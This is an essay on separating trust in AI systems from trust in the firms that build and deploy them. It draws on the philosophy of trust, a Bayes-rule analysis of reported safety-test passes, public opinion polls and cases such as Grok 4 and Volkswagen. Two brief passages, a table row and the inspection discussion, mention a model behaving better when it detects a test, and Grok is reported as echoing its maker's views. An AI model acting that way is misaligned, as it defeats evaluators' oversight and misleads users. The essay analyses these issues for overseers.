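# Separating trust in AI systems from trust in the firms that deploy them

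## Trust in people, machines and institutions

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can fail the people who depend on it because it does not work, or because its makers lied to customers and regulators about what it would do. A test may expose a fault in the program but miss such a lie. The difference matters to overseers, meaning anyone who has to judge the system from outside, such as a regulator, an auditor, a large buyer or a court.

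A hospital might buy a program for reading chest X-rays because the seller states that it misses only 2 tumours in every 100. Doctors who act on its readings expect the program to perform as it did in the seller's tests. They also take the seller's word that the tests took place, that they produced this figure, and that the hospital received the same program. The doctors may have to believe two firms, the developer, which builds the underlying model, and the deployer, which puts it to use in a product or service. Sometimes one firm does both.

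Everyday English uses the word "trust" for people, machines and institutions alike. Philosophers and sociologists began separating the word's meanings well before current AI systems existed, and an overseer can borrow most of the necessary distinctions from them.

### Reliance, trust and betrayal

Much of the philosophical work starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In one of her examples, someone has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop, but customers with nowhere else to go still buy there. They count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners away, and on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he wants to keep his profits. This is reliance, which means acting on the expectation that something will work, with no view about whether anyone means well. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another person's good will. The customers may also have some trust in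 the shopkeeper if they believe he does not want them to come to harm, though Baier adds that he may want this only as long as it doesn't reduce his profits.

Failed reliance can disappoint people, but only failed trust can let them down or betray them. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. They had never depended on his good will. Her wording leaves room for a case between disappointment and betrayal. Someone who sincerely promises to help and then falls ill lets a friend down, but few people would call it betrayal, a word that fits a breach of trust by someone who could have honoured it.

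Baier also treats trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another with a particular thing, such as a child or a secret. Saying that one trusts a firm therefore means little without specifying what the firm is entrusted with. Whoever is entrusted with something usually has some discretion in looking after it, within limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant it kindly. A deployer that received patient records for diagnosis and used them to train another product would go wrong in the same way.

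Good will is hard to look for in a company. Katherine Hawley's 2014 paper *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* bases trust on commitment instead. Hawley defines trusting someone to do something as believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Nobody trusts a shelf to hold books in this sense, since a shelf has no commitments and nobody would blame it for falling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats another of her cases, in which a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and a second person habitually eats the leftovers. The second person has no grounds for complaint if there are no leftovers one day, but would be owed an apology if the two had planned to eat together.

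Some dealings call for neither trust nor distrust. Two armed strangers who meet in a lawless desert have promised each other nothing, so if one shoots the other, he is vicious but not untrustworthy. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, accepts Hawley's view of such cases and most of her account, but corrects one detail. A shopper believes an online retailer's promise to deliver by Christmas, yet buys from a local store because she wants to support it. Hawley's wording would wrongly imply that she distrusts the retailer. Tallant therefore adds that distrust must come from doubts about whether the other party will keep its commitment. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, adds that the commitment must be what motivates the person. A friend who forgets her promise to come to the pub, and turns up only because she promised somebody else, has given no evidence of being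 trustworthy.

A firm's commitments are easier to check than its good will, because an overseer can find them in contracts, licences and published policies and compare them with the firm's conduct. But if trust depends on commitment, a firm that has promised nothing can do a great deal of harm without breaking anyone's trust. The law closes part of that gap because, as Bennett points out, a company commits itself to obeying the pollution rules by choosing to run a factory. If the two accounts are combined, trust is reliance on someone to honour a commitment or to care about one's interests, and it leaves the truster open to betrayal.

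### Competence and good faith

In *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983), the sociologist Bernard Barber made a distinction close to the one between a faulty AI system and a disloyal firm. Besides a general expectation that the natural and moral order will hold, he identified two narrower expectations involved in trust. People expect a doctor or an official to be competent in the role, and to honour a fiduciary duty to put others' interests first. A surgeon can meet one expectation and fail the other, for example by botching a necessary operation despite good intentions, or by skilfully performing an unnecessary one for the fee. Patients who say they have lost trust in a surgeon could therefore be doubting the surgeon's competence or the surgeon's motives.

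In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who studied trust inside organisations, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Lukyanenko, Maass and Storey, 2022) compares this definition with nine others. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also identified three qualities that make a party worth trusting. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) summarises them as ability, the capacity to deliver what others expect; benevolence, the intention to do so; and integrity, a consistent adherence to principles.

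Ability corresponds to Barber's competence. Benevolence and integrity roughly split his concept of fiduciary duty, and a company can have one without the other. It may care little for its users but keep every promise to them as a matter of policy, or it may sincerely want to help them but break its own safety rules to release a useful product sooner.

If a hospital's X-ray program misses far more tumours in images from older scanners and nobody foresaw this, the program lacks ability. If the seller had seen the poor results and left them out of the brochure, the program is no worse and the patients suffer the same harm, but the firm has shown a lack of integrity. An overseer would look for the fault in images and error counts, but establishing the deception requires finding out who knew about the results and what they told the hospital. People also react differently to the two kinds of failure.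 In economists' experiments, they want better odds to stake money on another person's choice than to stake it on chance.

The correspondence is not exact, because firms have abilities too. An honest developer may be bad at testing. One therefore has to assess the ability of both the system and the firm, but the benevolence and integrity of only the firm.

### Trust in firms

It is disputed whether a firm itself can have such qualities, as distinct from the people who work there. Hawley (2017), in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, doubted that anyone needs to think of companies and other groups as trustworthy or untrustworthy, rather than just reliable or unreliable. She did not claim to have shown that groups cannot be trustworthy, but argued that people would lose little by giving up the distinction between trust and reliance for groups, and a great deal by giving it up for individuals.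 A person who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth. A spokesperson who issues a company's statement does not, and one can make sense of the practice without supposing that the company does. The statement comes out of internal procedures, much as a reading comes out of a complicated machine, so it is sensible to ask how accurate such statements tend to be. On Hawley's view, people angered by a false statement can properly direct their anger at the individuals who designed, ran or supervised the process, even if nobody knows their names, just as a householder can resent whoever wrote graffiti on the front door.

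Bennett's reply centres on the example of a factory that may be polluting a town's water. A resident can believe the company's public statements, read the evidence it files with the environmental regulator, or test the waste water. Unlike testing the water, believing the statements means relying on the company's honesty, since it could have worded them to mislead. Bennett also argues that trust in a company's staff cannot always replace trust in the company. Confidence in an institution can survive a change of personnel, and an organisation full of decent people may still be too dysfunctional to keep its word. He largely grants Hawley's doubts about whether it makes sense to resent a company. His argument requires only that companies can take on commitments, act on them, and respond to reasons that other people give them.

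Bennett's account is more useful to an overseer because it explains why a water sample and a press release call for different checks. Hawley's point about individuals still matters when a court has to decide whom to punish. It is also consistent with security technologist Bruce Schneier's warning in *AI and Trust* that people tend to mistake companies for friends, when companies are services that behave only as well as the law and their reputations make them. People can trust a firm to keep a commitment without believing that it cares about anyone.

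### Trust in machines

Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan compared AI with three philosophical accounts of trust. The first treats trust as a rational prediction from past performance. AI can satisfy that account, but Ryan thought it describes reliance. The second requires good will in the trusted party, and the third requires that others can hold that party responsible. Ryan argued that AI meets neither condition, because it has no feelings towards its users and cannot answer for what it does. He also thought talk of trusting AI was harmful, because it draws responsibility away from the people who develop and use the systems. AI has improved enormously since 2020, but better performance does not by itself answer his argument, which concerns motives and answerability.

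Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues reach much the same view in the philosophical part of *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (2025), their survey of four disciplines. In their view, a malfunctioning AI system disappoints its users but does not betray them. They would keep the word "trust" for designers, developers and deployers, who can explain their conduct when challenged.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that "trust" describes users' attitude to AI systems better than "reliance". They reason that people merely rely on a stool because they attribute no intentions to it, whereas users do attribute intentions to AI systems, however mistakenly. On their definition, a person trusts a model if she believes that it can keep to some contract and accepts vulnerability to what it does, knowing that things may go wrong. A contract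 is any behaviour that the user expects, such as accuracy on a certain kind of case or equal treatment of different groups. The model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

Jacovi and colleagues then separate warranted from unwarranted trust by its cause. A doctor may trust a diagnostic program because it diagnoses well, or because its screens look expensive. To find out which, they propose measuring the user's trust, changing how well the program works, and measuring trust again. The more trust changes with performance, the more of it was warranted. If it doesn't change, something else produced it, such as the interface.

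An overseer can test whether doctors' trust in a program follows its accuracy, but no such procedure is available for trust in the developer. Some users trust a system because they trust the team that built it. Jacovi and colleagues call this interpersonal trust by proxy and say that their definition of warranted trust does not apply to it. A person who is able and willing to do what was expected may still fail through bad luck, so it is hard to say afterwards who deserved trust. The overseer therefore learns nothing about the developer's honesty from testing doctors' trust in the program.

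Jacovi and colleagues also disagree with Ryan less than it seems. They accept that an automated system has no intent of its own, and they chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. Both sides place the obligation on people but differ over what to call the user's state of mind.

In *Trust as an unquestioning attitude*, Nguyen (2022) describes another sense of trust, one that requires no good will. To trust in this sense is to rely on a resource while suspending deliberation about whether it is reliable. Doctors can come to trust an X-ray program in this way, and an overseer would want to know if they had, because they may have stopped looking for its mistakes. However, this trust is an attitude of the doctors and does not make the program capable of betraying them.

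In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) argue that earlier accounts either reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents, which makes the phrase "trustworthy AI" incoherent, or reduce it to reliability. They look for a middle position based on the trust people place in institutions. They treat AI as a complex system embedded in a larger institution, and count it as trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both. They limit the claim to systems that inform decisions about whether a person qualifies for some benefit, such as a loan, or some harm.

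This account makes it hard to tell a faulty system from a dishonest firm because it combines them into one object of judgment. If "the AI" includes a bank's scoring model as well as the bank's staff and procedures, then the evidence it provides is evidence that people at the bank chose to publish. Judging the whole untrustworthy doesn't show whether the model produced bad scores or the bank hid something. That is a good reason to keep to the plainer usage, in which people rely on systems and trust the firms and individuals behind them. Still, Purves and his co-authors are right that hardly anyone encounters an AI system outside an institution.

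### Trust in systems and institutions

Sociologists came to study impersonal trust through money, law and expert knowledge. Niklas Luhmann regarded trust as a way of coping with complexity. As Tropmann-Frick and colleagues explain his view, nobody can gather enough information to be sure how others will act, so at some point a person decides to stop looking and take the risk. In a large society, much of this trust cannot rest on personal acquaintance. Luhmann called confidence in the working of an impersonal order "system trust". For example, someone who accepts a banknote has confidence in money without needing an opinion about any central banker's character.

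In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), Luhmann also distinguished confidence from trust. People have confidence when they do not consider alternatives. For example, they assume that tap water is safe, because they could hardly live if they doubted everything like that. Trust begins when they see a choice and a risk. The example in *trust and risk giddens and luhmann* (2017), an online extract on his view, is a used-car buyer who could have bought a new car, knows that this one may be a dud, and depends on the salesperson or the firm's reputation. People whose confidence is disappointed tend to blame circumstances, while those whose trust is disappointed may also regret their own choice.

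One AI system can involve both attitudes. A bank that picks a loan-scoring program from several sellers is in the position of the car buyer. Its loan applicants mostly are not, because they had no say in which program scored them and may not know that one did.

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Anthony Giddens (1990) uses the term "expert systems" for bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise much of daily life, such as medicine or aviation. (Computer scientists use the same term for a type of program.) Lay people cannot check this knowledge. They encounter it at access points, where they deal in person with a representative such as a doctor or a member of a cabin crew. Sociologists call the conduct of these representatives facework. Knowles and Richards explain that representatives who visibly follow the system's rules help to turn the trust people give one another face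 to face into trust in the system. Trust in a representative can also differ from trust in the system, since a patient may distrust a hospital but trust one doctor in it.

The access point of an AI system may be a fluent chatbot rather than a person. Schneier warns that such an interface resembles a person while the organisation and machinery behind it resemble a bureaucracy, and that companies profit when users mistake the service for a friend. A chatbot's courtesy is a design choice and poor evidence about either the system or the firm, whereas a doctor's courtesy is at least weak evidence about the doctor.

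In a 1986 study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920, Lynne Zucker described three ways of producing trust. It can grow out of a record of past dealings, rest on shared characteristics such as family background or ethnicity, or come from institutions such as professional licences and regulations, which allow strangers to do business. In her account, immigration, internal migration and unstable businesses disrupted the two older kinds of trust, and institutional trust largely replaced them. All three have some place in AI. A track record gives people some reason to trust a system, though less when the developer replaces its model every few months. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people who suffer discrimination may have more incentive to trust tools from teams that represent them, which is trust based on shared characteristics.

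In judging AI, institutional trust means trust in the rules, sanctions and bodies that keep organisations honest. It is easy to confuse with trust in an organisation. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues, for instance, use "systemic trust" for a user's trust in the company that produced a chatbot. Knowles and Richards insist on the difference and reserve the word "institution" for the wider order that sets rules for such companies and can enforce them. For example, someone may think her bank is greedy but still keep her savings there because she trusts banking supervision and deposit insurance.

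### Public trust and the regulatory order

*The Sanction of Authority* bases its main argument on that distinction. Knowles and Richards argue that most researchers who study trust in AI assume a user who examines a particular system, finds it trustworthy and decides to use it. In their view, members of the public can do none of this. They lack the expertise to judge a single model, let alone all the models they come across, often without knowing it. They cannot estimate the risks, and they do not really adopt AI, since they are subject to it whether they like it or not. Because they cannot take their business elsewhere, their distrust puts no market pressure on companies to do better.

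On this account, they can judge whether AI in general operates under an order that works. Knowles and Richards take the elements of such an order from Giddens. It needs norms, visible penalties for breaking them, and somebody with the power to inspect systems and enforce the rules. It also needs a shared language in which a word like "fair" has a meaning definite enough to check. Each element depends on the others. If offenders escape punishment, for example, the norms lose their legitimacy.

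Documentation connects the elements. Developers would record the facts about a model, including its training data and test results, and outside expert auditors would examine the record, guided by a body of earlier decisions, somewhat like case law. The public would not have to read it. Knowles and Richards even say that explaining the inner workings of AI to the public would erode trust, since it implies that citizens should do the checking themselves. They are equally doubtful about companies that certify their own systems.

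The paper argues from theory and offers no survey or experiment to show that missing regulation makes people distrust AI more than alarming films or bad experiences do. Richards works at IBM and co-wrote its proposal for FactSheets, a form of AI documentation that the paper draws on. Neither point weakens the more basic observation that most people who live with AI cannot judge the systems or the firms and depend on somebody else to do it.

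Schneier reaches a similar conclusion from a security perspective. He argues that trust between strangers depends on governments, and that restrictions should fall on the organisations that build and control AI because the systems have no agency of their own. Such rules would still require someone to examine the systems, because a firm can keep all its commitments and still release a faulty product. The examiners would also need the public's trust. The sociologist Susan Shapiro took up this question of who guards the guardians in the 1980s.

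## Finding out whom a safety claim asks you to trust

Suppose a hospital is choosing a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines, and the seller writes in its brochure that "this model passed its safety tests". If the hospital believes this claim, it is trusting several parties, though the brochure may name only one.

Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, started from 78 texts and found three things that people might trust or distrust: the technology, the organisations behind it, and the wider structures of law and sanctions. For a claim about tests, it helps to divide the organisations into the developer, the deployer and the laboratory that ran the tests, because each can go wrong while the others do their jobs.

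| Party | What the buyer takes for granted | What would make the claim false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| System | It behaves in use as it did in the tests | It gives dangerous answers to questions that the tests left out, or behaves better when it detects a test |
| Developer | It reported every result, and supplies the model that earned them | It left out failed runs, trained the model on the test questions, or altered the model afterwards |
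| Deployer | It runs the same model with the same safeguards, for a purpose the tests covered | It switched to a cheaper version, removed a filter, or gave a general chatbot the job of advising patients |
| Tester | It had the skill, time and access to find dangerous behaviour, and reported what it found | It used weak tests, saw only what the developer chose to show, or softened its report to keep a client |
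| Regulator | It has defined what counts as a pass and will punish a false report | It set the bar too low, never checks the reports, or has no power over the firm |

In some of these cases the brochure is literally true, such as when the model did pass a test but the test was weak. But the seller knows the hospital wants to find out whether the chatbot is safe for its patients, so the claim misleads whenever passing the test is little evidence that it is.

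An overseer can find out whom the sentence asks them to trust by questioning it a few words at a time. "This model" means a particular version, and only the developer and deployer can say whether the hospital will receive it. "Passed" implies a pass mark that somebody chose and a number of attempts that the brochure omits. "Its safety tests" could cover almost anything. A developer may have tested thoroughly whether the model helps people build weapons but never asked it about taking sleeping pills with alcohol.

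Some of the parties may be missing. Developers often test their own models, in which case the buyer relies on the developer twice, and for some uses no regulator has set a standard. Even when all five parties are present, one of them may well have failed. If each had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all five did their jobs would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In practice the failures are unlikely to be independent. A developer that hides bad results has reason to look for a lenient tester, so an overseer should hesitate to count the tester's report as a second opinion.

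### What a reported pass is worth

Doubts about the tests and doubts about the developer affect the value of a pass in different ways. A small calculation shows how, using Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising an estimate when new evidence arrives:

P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ P(pass)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the chance that a model is unsafe, given that its developer has reported a pass. P(unsafe) is the prior, the chance that the model is unsafe before anyone hears the result. P(pass) is the chance that a developer reports a pass, counting safe and unsafe models together.

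Suppose the prior chance that a model is unsafe is 10%, so that out of 10,000 models, 1,000 are unsafe and 9,000 are safe. The tests wrongly fail 1% of safe models and miss the faults in 10% of unsafe ones. If the developer is certain to report the results honestly, it reports passes for 8,910 safe models and 100 unsafe ones. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 100 in 9,010, or about 1.1%.

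Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer is dishonest and would report a pass whatever the tests found. Of the 1,000 unsafe models, 800 come from honest developers, who report a pass for 80 of them. The other 200 come from dishonest developers, who report a pass for all of them. Among the safe models, 7,128 from honest developers and 1,800 from dishonest ones are reported as passing. Now 280 of the 9,208 models reported as passing are unsafe, or 3.0%.

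A better test reduces the risk much less when the developer might be dishonest. If the developer were surely honest, a test that let through only 1% of unsafe models would cut the risk from 1.1% to 0.11%. With a 20% chance of dishonesty, the same test would cut it only from 3.0% to 2.3%, because it catches 72 more of the honest developers' unsafe models but none of the 200 that dishonest developers approve.

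| Chance that the developer is dishonest | Test lets through 10% of unsafe models | Test lets through 1% | Perfect test for unsafe models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.66% | 0.56% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% |

*Chance that a model is unsafe after its developer reports a pass, with a prior of 10%*

Better tests help less when most of the risk comes from the chance that the reporter is dishonest. In the bottom row, even a test that never missed an unsafe model would leave a risk of 2.2%. An overseer who could make only one improvement would do better to keep the original test and reduce the chance of dishonesty from 20% to 5%, which lowers the risk to 1.6%. One way to do that is to have an outside tester send the results straight to the overseer.

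This calculation assumes that dishonest developers' models are as safe as everyone else's. That is generous, since a firm willing to make up a passing result has less reason to pay for safety work. If 30% of dishonest developers' models were unsafe, and still 10% of honest developers', a reported pass on the original test would leave a 7.4% chance that the model is unsafe. The better test would lower that only to 6.7%.

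A long run of passes can also be evidence that a developer is dishonest. In this example, an honest developer reports a pass about 90% of the time, so it has roughly a 35% chance of reporting ten in a row, while a dishonest one is certain to. By Bayes' rule, ten straight passes should raise the probability that the developer is dishonest from 20% to about 41%. Honest firms also produce long runs of passes by repairing faulty models before release, but they can show this by publishing the earlier failures.

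The 20% here is only an illustration, because nobody can measure a firm's chance of lying to the nearest percentage point. The method is more useful for deciding which doubt to reduce first than for producing a risk figure to put in a contract.

### Surveys of trust in AI and in its makers

Few members of the public will do this arithmetic, but pollsters have asked them about AI and its makers separately. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked the same respondents about both in March 2026, repeating questions from its April 2025 poll. EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) reports that the 2026 sample was 1,397 US adults reached by telephone, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. In that sample, 21% said they could trust "the information generated by AI" most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% in 2025. Asked whether AI development is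 led by "people or organizations that represent your interests", 5% said yes in both years, but the share who said no rose from 37% to 47%. Opinion of the makers worsened while opinion of the output barely changed, which suggests that people were not giving a single answer to both questions.

People also distinguish between the organisations that use AI. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the polling firm Morning Consult's results from 1,048 US adults on 6 May 2026. Asked how much they trusted AI in general, 36% said not at all, up from 27% the previous August. The firm also asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. The share who said a party could, minus the share who said it could not, was −1 for healthcare providers, −14 for AI companies and −28 for the federal government. Respondents may have pictured different uses in each case, but their opinion of the technology alone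 can't easily explain these differences.

Morning Consult's separate brand tracking gives ChatGPT a net trust score of +18 in the United States and its maker, OpenAI, about +9. This is weak evidence that people trust the product more than the firm behind it. Morning Consult asks the same question about every brand, whether people trust it to do the right thing, which is a strange question to ask about a chatbot, and 44% had no opinion of OpenAI.

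Two other polls, both from February 2026, measured these opinions separately. YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and 59% answered not too much or none. Because the polls used different samples, we cannot tell from these similar totals whether the same people hold both opinions. More usefully, Pew also asked the 2,502 respondents who did not use chatbots about their reasons. Distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major reason for 45%, and concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason for 54%. Accuracy depends on how well the chatbot works, while the firm mostly decides how personal data is used.

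The word "responsibly" limits what an overseer can learn from these polls. Bentley University and the polling company Gallup also used it when they asked Americans, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Gallup (2026) reported that 27% trusted businesses a lot or some, down from 31% in 2025. Someone who thinks firms are honest but careless and someone who thinks they lie would both give a low answer. So although the polls separate trust in AI from trust in its makers, they don't show whether respondents doubt the makers' competence or their good faith.

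The largest survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. It is also the oldest of these polls, with interviews running from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. About 65% of respondents trusted the technical ability of AI systems, such as their accuracy, but only 52% trusted their safety and ethical soundness. A separate question covered confidence in various organisations "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". In advanced economies, 64% of people had moderate to high confidence in big technology companies, compared with 84% in emerging economies.

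People can tell AI and its makers apart, but their opinions of the two are connected. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found a correlation of 0.54 between confidence in the organisations and trust in AI systems, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 29%, which is substantial but less than half.

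Trust in AI was more closely related (0.67) to the belief that existing laws and safeguards were adequate. This gives Knowles and Richards's argument about public trust and regulation some of the survey support it lacked. It doesn't prove the argument, though, because 83% of respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country. Many of them may have been expressing a general feeling about AI or their government rather than judging the rules.

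There are signs of the same spillover in China. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Those who trusted governing institutions more had stronger emotional trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, relative to ChatGPT, and judged its competence more favourably. The sample leaned towards young students, and a single survey cannot establish causation. Still, confidence in a government does not show how accurate a model is, so an overseer should not treat a product's popularity as evidence that it works.

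### Whether product and firm can be separated

Perhaps people mix their opinions of a firm and its product because the two are not fully separate. A developer chooses what its model learns from, which answers to reward and what standing instructions to give it, so the developer's aims shape the product. In July 2025 users and journalists reported that Grok 4, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on disputed subjects such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Telling people who distrusted Musk to judge Grok on its own merits made little sense.

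*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that estimates people's risk of future illness. Nothing is wrong with the program, and independent agencies have certified that it meets every relevant requirement. A health insurer then uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. Paaßen and colleagues argue that customers may still be right to distrust the system, because the insurer would make more money by overestimating their risks, even if it does not do so. Improving the program's design would not remove that reason for distrust.

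Both cases show that a certificate for the system cannot settle whether to trust the firm, but they do not show that the two judgments are the same. Grok's searches were visible, and other users could test its behaviour by asking it the same questions. Whether xAI had wanted this behaviour was a separate question. xAI said that the model had inferred that it should align itself with its maker and had searched for Musk's views, and that the company had since changed the instructions. An investigator would need training records and internal messages to check that account, because further questions to Grok could only show how it behaves. The remedies also differ, since new instructions may stop the searches but give no assurance that xAI would tell the public about a bias it had introduced on purpose.

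An overseer can examine the insurer in the same way. To find out whether the program overstates risk, the overseer compares its predictions with what happened later. Of the people it gave a 20% risk of some illness, about 20 in 100 should have developed it. If only 10 did, the program needs correcting. If the scores are accurate and the insurer uses them to turn sick people away, a more accurate program would only make the refusals more efficient, and customers need a rule about what insurers may do with such scores.

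A broader objection comes from the socio-technical view, which treats technology and the people around it as a single arrangement. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) describes trust as a relationship that people experience, not a property that engineers can build into a system. On this account, people never trust an AI system alone, but as part of an arrangement that includes institutions, professionals and ways of holding someone to account. Workers in that arrangement often interpret the system's output, challenge it or make up for its faults. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may also have good reason to distrust a system even if it complies with every formal principle.

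This is a persuasive description of how trust arises, and it fits the correlations in the surveys. A patient may follow the hospital chatbot's advice mainly because she believes a pharmacist checks its answers. But if the pharmacist stops checking, the patient is in more danger even though the chatbot makes no more mistakes than before, and retraining the chatbot would not restore the checks.

The socio-technical view does help an overseer find failures that they would miss by examining each party alone. The developer may have assumed that a pharmacist would check every answer, while the hospital assumed that a model that had passed its tests needed no checking. Each could produce documents showing it had done its part properly. The overseer would have to examine how the chatbot and the staff work together, and then make one party responsible for checking the answers.

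Sometimes a single document is evidence about both the product and the firm. For instance, a written instruction to make a chatbot recommend its owner's medicines would explain the slanted advice and show that the firm intended it. The overseer would still have to address the model and the firm separately, because a fine would not change the model already running in the hospital, and retraining the model would not give the hospital a reason to believe the firm's later claims.

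## Telling unreliability, carelessness and bad faith apart

Suppose the hospital's X-ray program misses 15 tumours in every 100, when the seller said it would miss 2. To tell whether the seller was unlucky, careless or dishonest, an overseer has to find out what the seller knew, what it could have done about the fault, and what it told the people relying on the program.

A system is technically unreliable if it does not do what its makers honestly claimed it would. For example, the seller of a program that analyzes scanner images might have tested it thoroughly and had no reason to expect it to fail on images from a new kind of scanner. A firm is careless if it intends no deception but takes less care than it should, for instance by never testing the program on images from scanners that many customers own. A firm acts in bad faith if it knowingly misleads or obstructs those who rely on it,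 or knowingly breaks its commitments to them.

| Failure | What the firm knew | What it could have done | What it told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical unreliability | Nothing of the fault, despite proper tests | Little, at any reasonable cost | What it believed, on good grounds |
| Carelessness | Less than it should have known | Run an ordinary test or follow up a warning | What it believed, on poor grounds |
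| Bad faith | That its statement was false, or that it was breaking a promise | Told the truth or kept the promise | Something misleading, or nothing when it owed a warning |
| Honest fault, later concealed | Nothing at the sale, but the fault later on | Warned customers on finding the fault | An honest account at first, then silence or a false one |

The last row describes a mixed case. Suppose the seller honestly reports good results in January, discovers the fault in June and keeps quiet until a doctor notices it in December. The program was unreliable all along, but the seller was dishonest only from June, when a warning would have let doctors check the readings themselves. The overseer therefore needs to know when the seller discovered the fault. If the overseer applied a single label to the whole year, they would either excuse six months of concealment or wrongly accuse the seller of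 lying at the sale.

A manager who suspects a fault can avoid finding out by cancelling the test that would confirm it, and can later say truthfully that she did not know. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated such wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, provided that the person believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who merely failed to wonder whether there was a fault was careless, not wilfully blind.

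### Signs of bad faith

Firms rarely admit to deception, so an overseer usually has to infer it. Every common sign of deception also has an innocent explanation, and the sign's value depends on whether further evidence can rule that explanation out.

**Records of prior knowledge.** Suppose an engineer reports in March that a program misses tumours on older scanners, and a brochure in May claims that it misses 2 in 100. The sequence suggests bad faith, but the report may have been one of thousands of unconfirmed complaints, and the brochure's author may never have seen it. A reply to the report from that author, or an earlier draft of the brochure that mentioned the problem, would rule out this innocent explanation.

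Overseers should be careful not to punish firms simply for keeping such records. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that people punish companies more severely for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the expected deaths than for taking a risk without formal analysis. *Moral heuristics* (Sunstein, 2005) imagines one company that knows its product will kill ten of its ten million customers, and another that knows its product gives each of its ten million customers a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein predicts, without having collected data, that people would punish the first company more. If regulators also punished firms more for calculating the harm, firms would learn to stop calculating it. Regulators would do better to ask whether the firm passed on what it knew.

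A seller that leaves bad results out of its brochure may win more contracts, but that gain alone is weak evidence of bad faith. Testing and repairs cost money, so almost any fault saves the firm something at first. A message in which a manager compares the cost of a warning with the sales it would lose is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the gain influenced the decision. A bonus for launching on time is ambiguous, because it tempts staff to rush as well as to lie.

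Suppose an auditor finds 20 mistakes by an insurer's claims program, and 18 of them favour the insurer. If each mistake were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least 18 would favour the insurer only about once in 5,000 audits. However, one faulty line of code could have caused all 18. The auditor may also have started from customers' complaints, and customers rarely complain about overpayments. Sampling all claims at random would avoid that bias. To help tell a coding accident from bad faith, the auditor could compare how quickly the insurer fixed overpayments and underpayments once it knew about them. If it fixed overpayments within days but left known underpayments for a year, an accident in the code would not explain the difference.

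**Safeguards may change when inspectors are present.** A hospital supplier, for example, might assign extra staff to review a chatbot's answers during an audit. Honest firms also prepare for inspections, and the inspectors may have received a newer version. A model may also learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the firm intending it. Overseers can establish the change by making unannounced visits and comparing logs from inspection days and ordinary days. To show intent, they need an instruction or code that makes the safeguard depend on the inspection. In 2015, for example, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then.

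A firm may give late, partial or changing answers to an overseer's questions because it is hiding something, because it does not yet understand its own fault, or because its lawyers worry about privacy law and trade secrets. To help tell these apart, the overseer can ask for a document they have already obtained elsewhere. If the firm denies that the document exists, a search record showing that the firm had found it would rule out an honest oversight. Correcting an account only after learning what the overseer can prove also suggests bad faith.

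### The Boeing 737 MAX

These signs are easier to weigh when investigators have obtained internal records, as they did after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft had flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

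MCAS did what its designers had specified. The mistake was to let one sensor activate it, although the aircraft carried two. More careful engineering would have avoided that, so on this evidence the design counts as carelessness.

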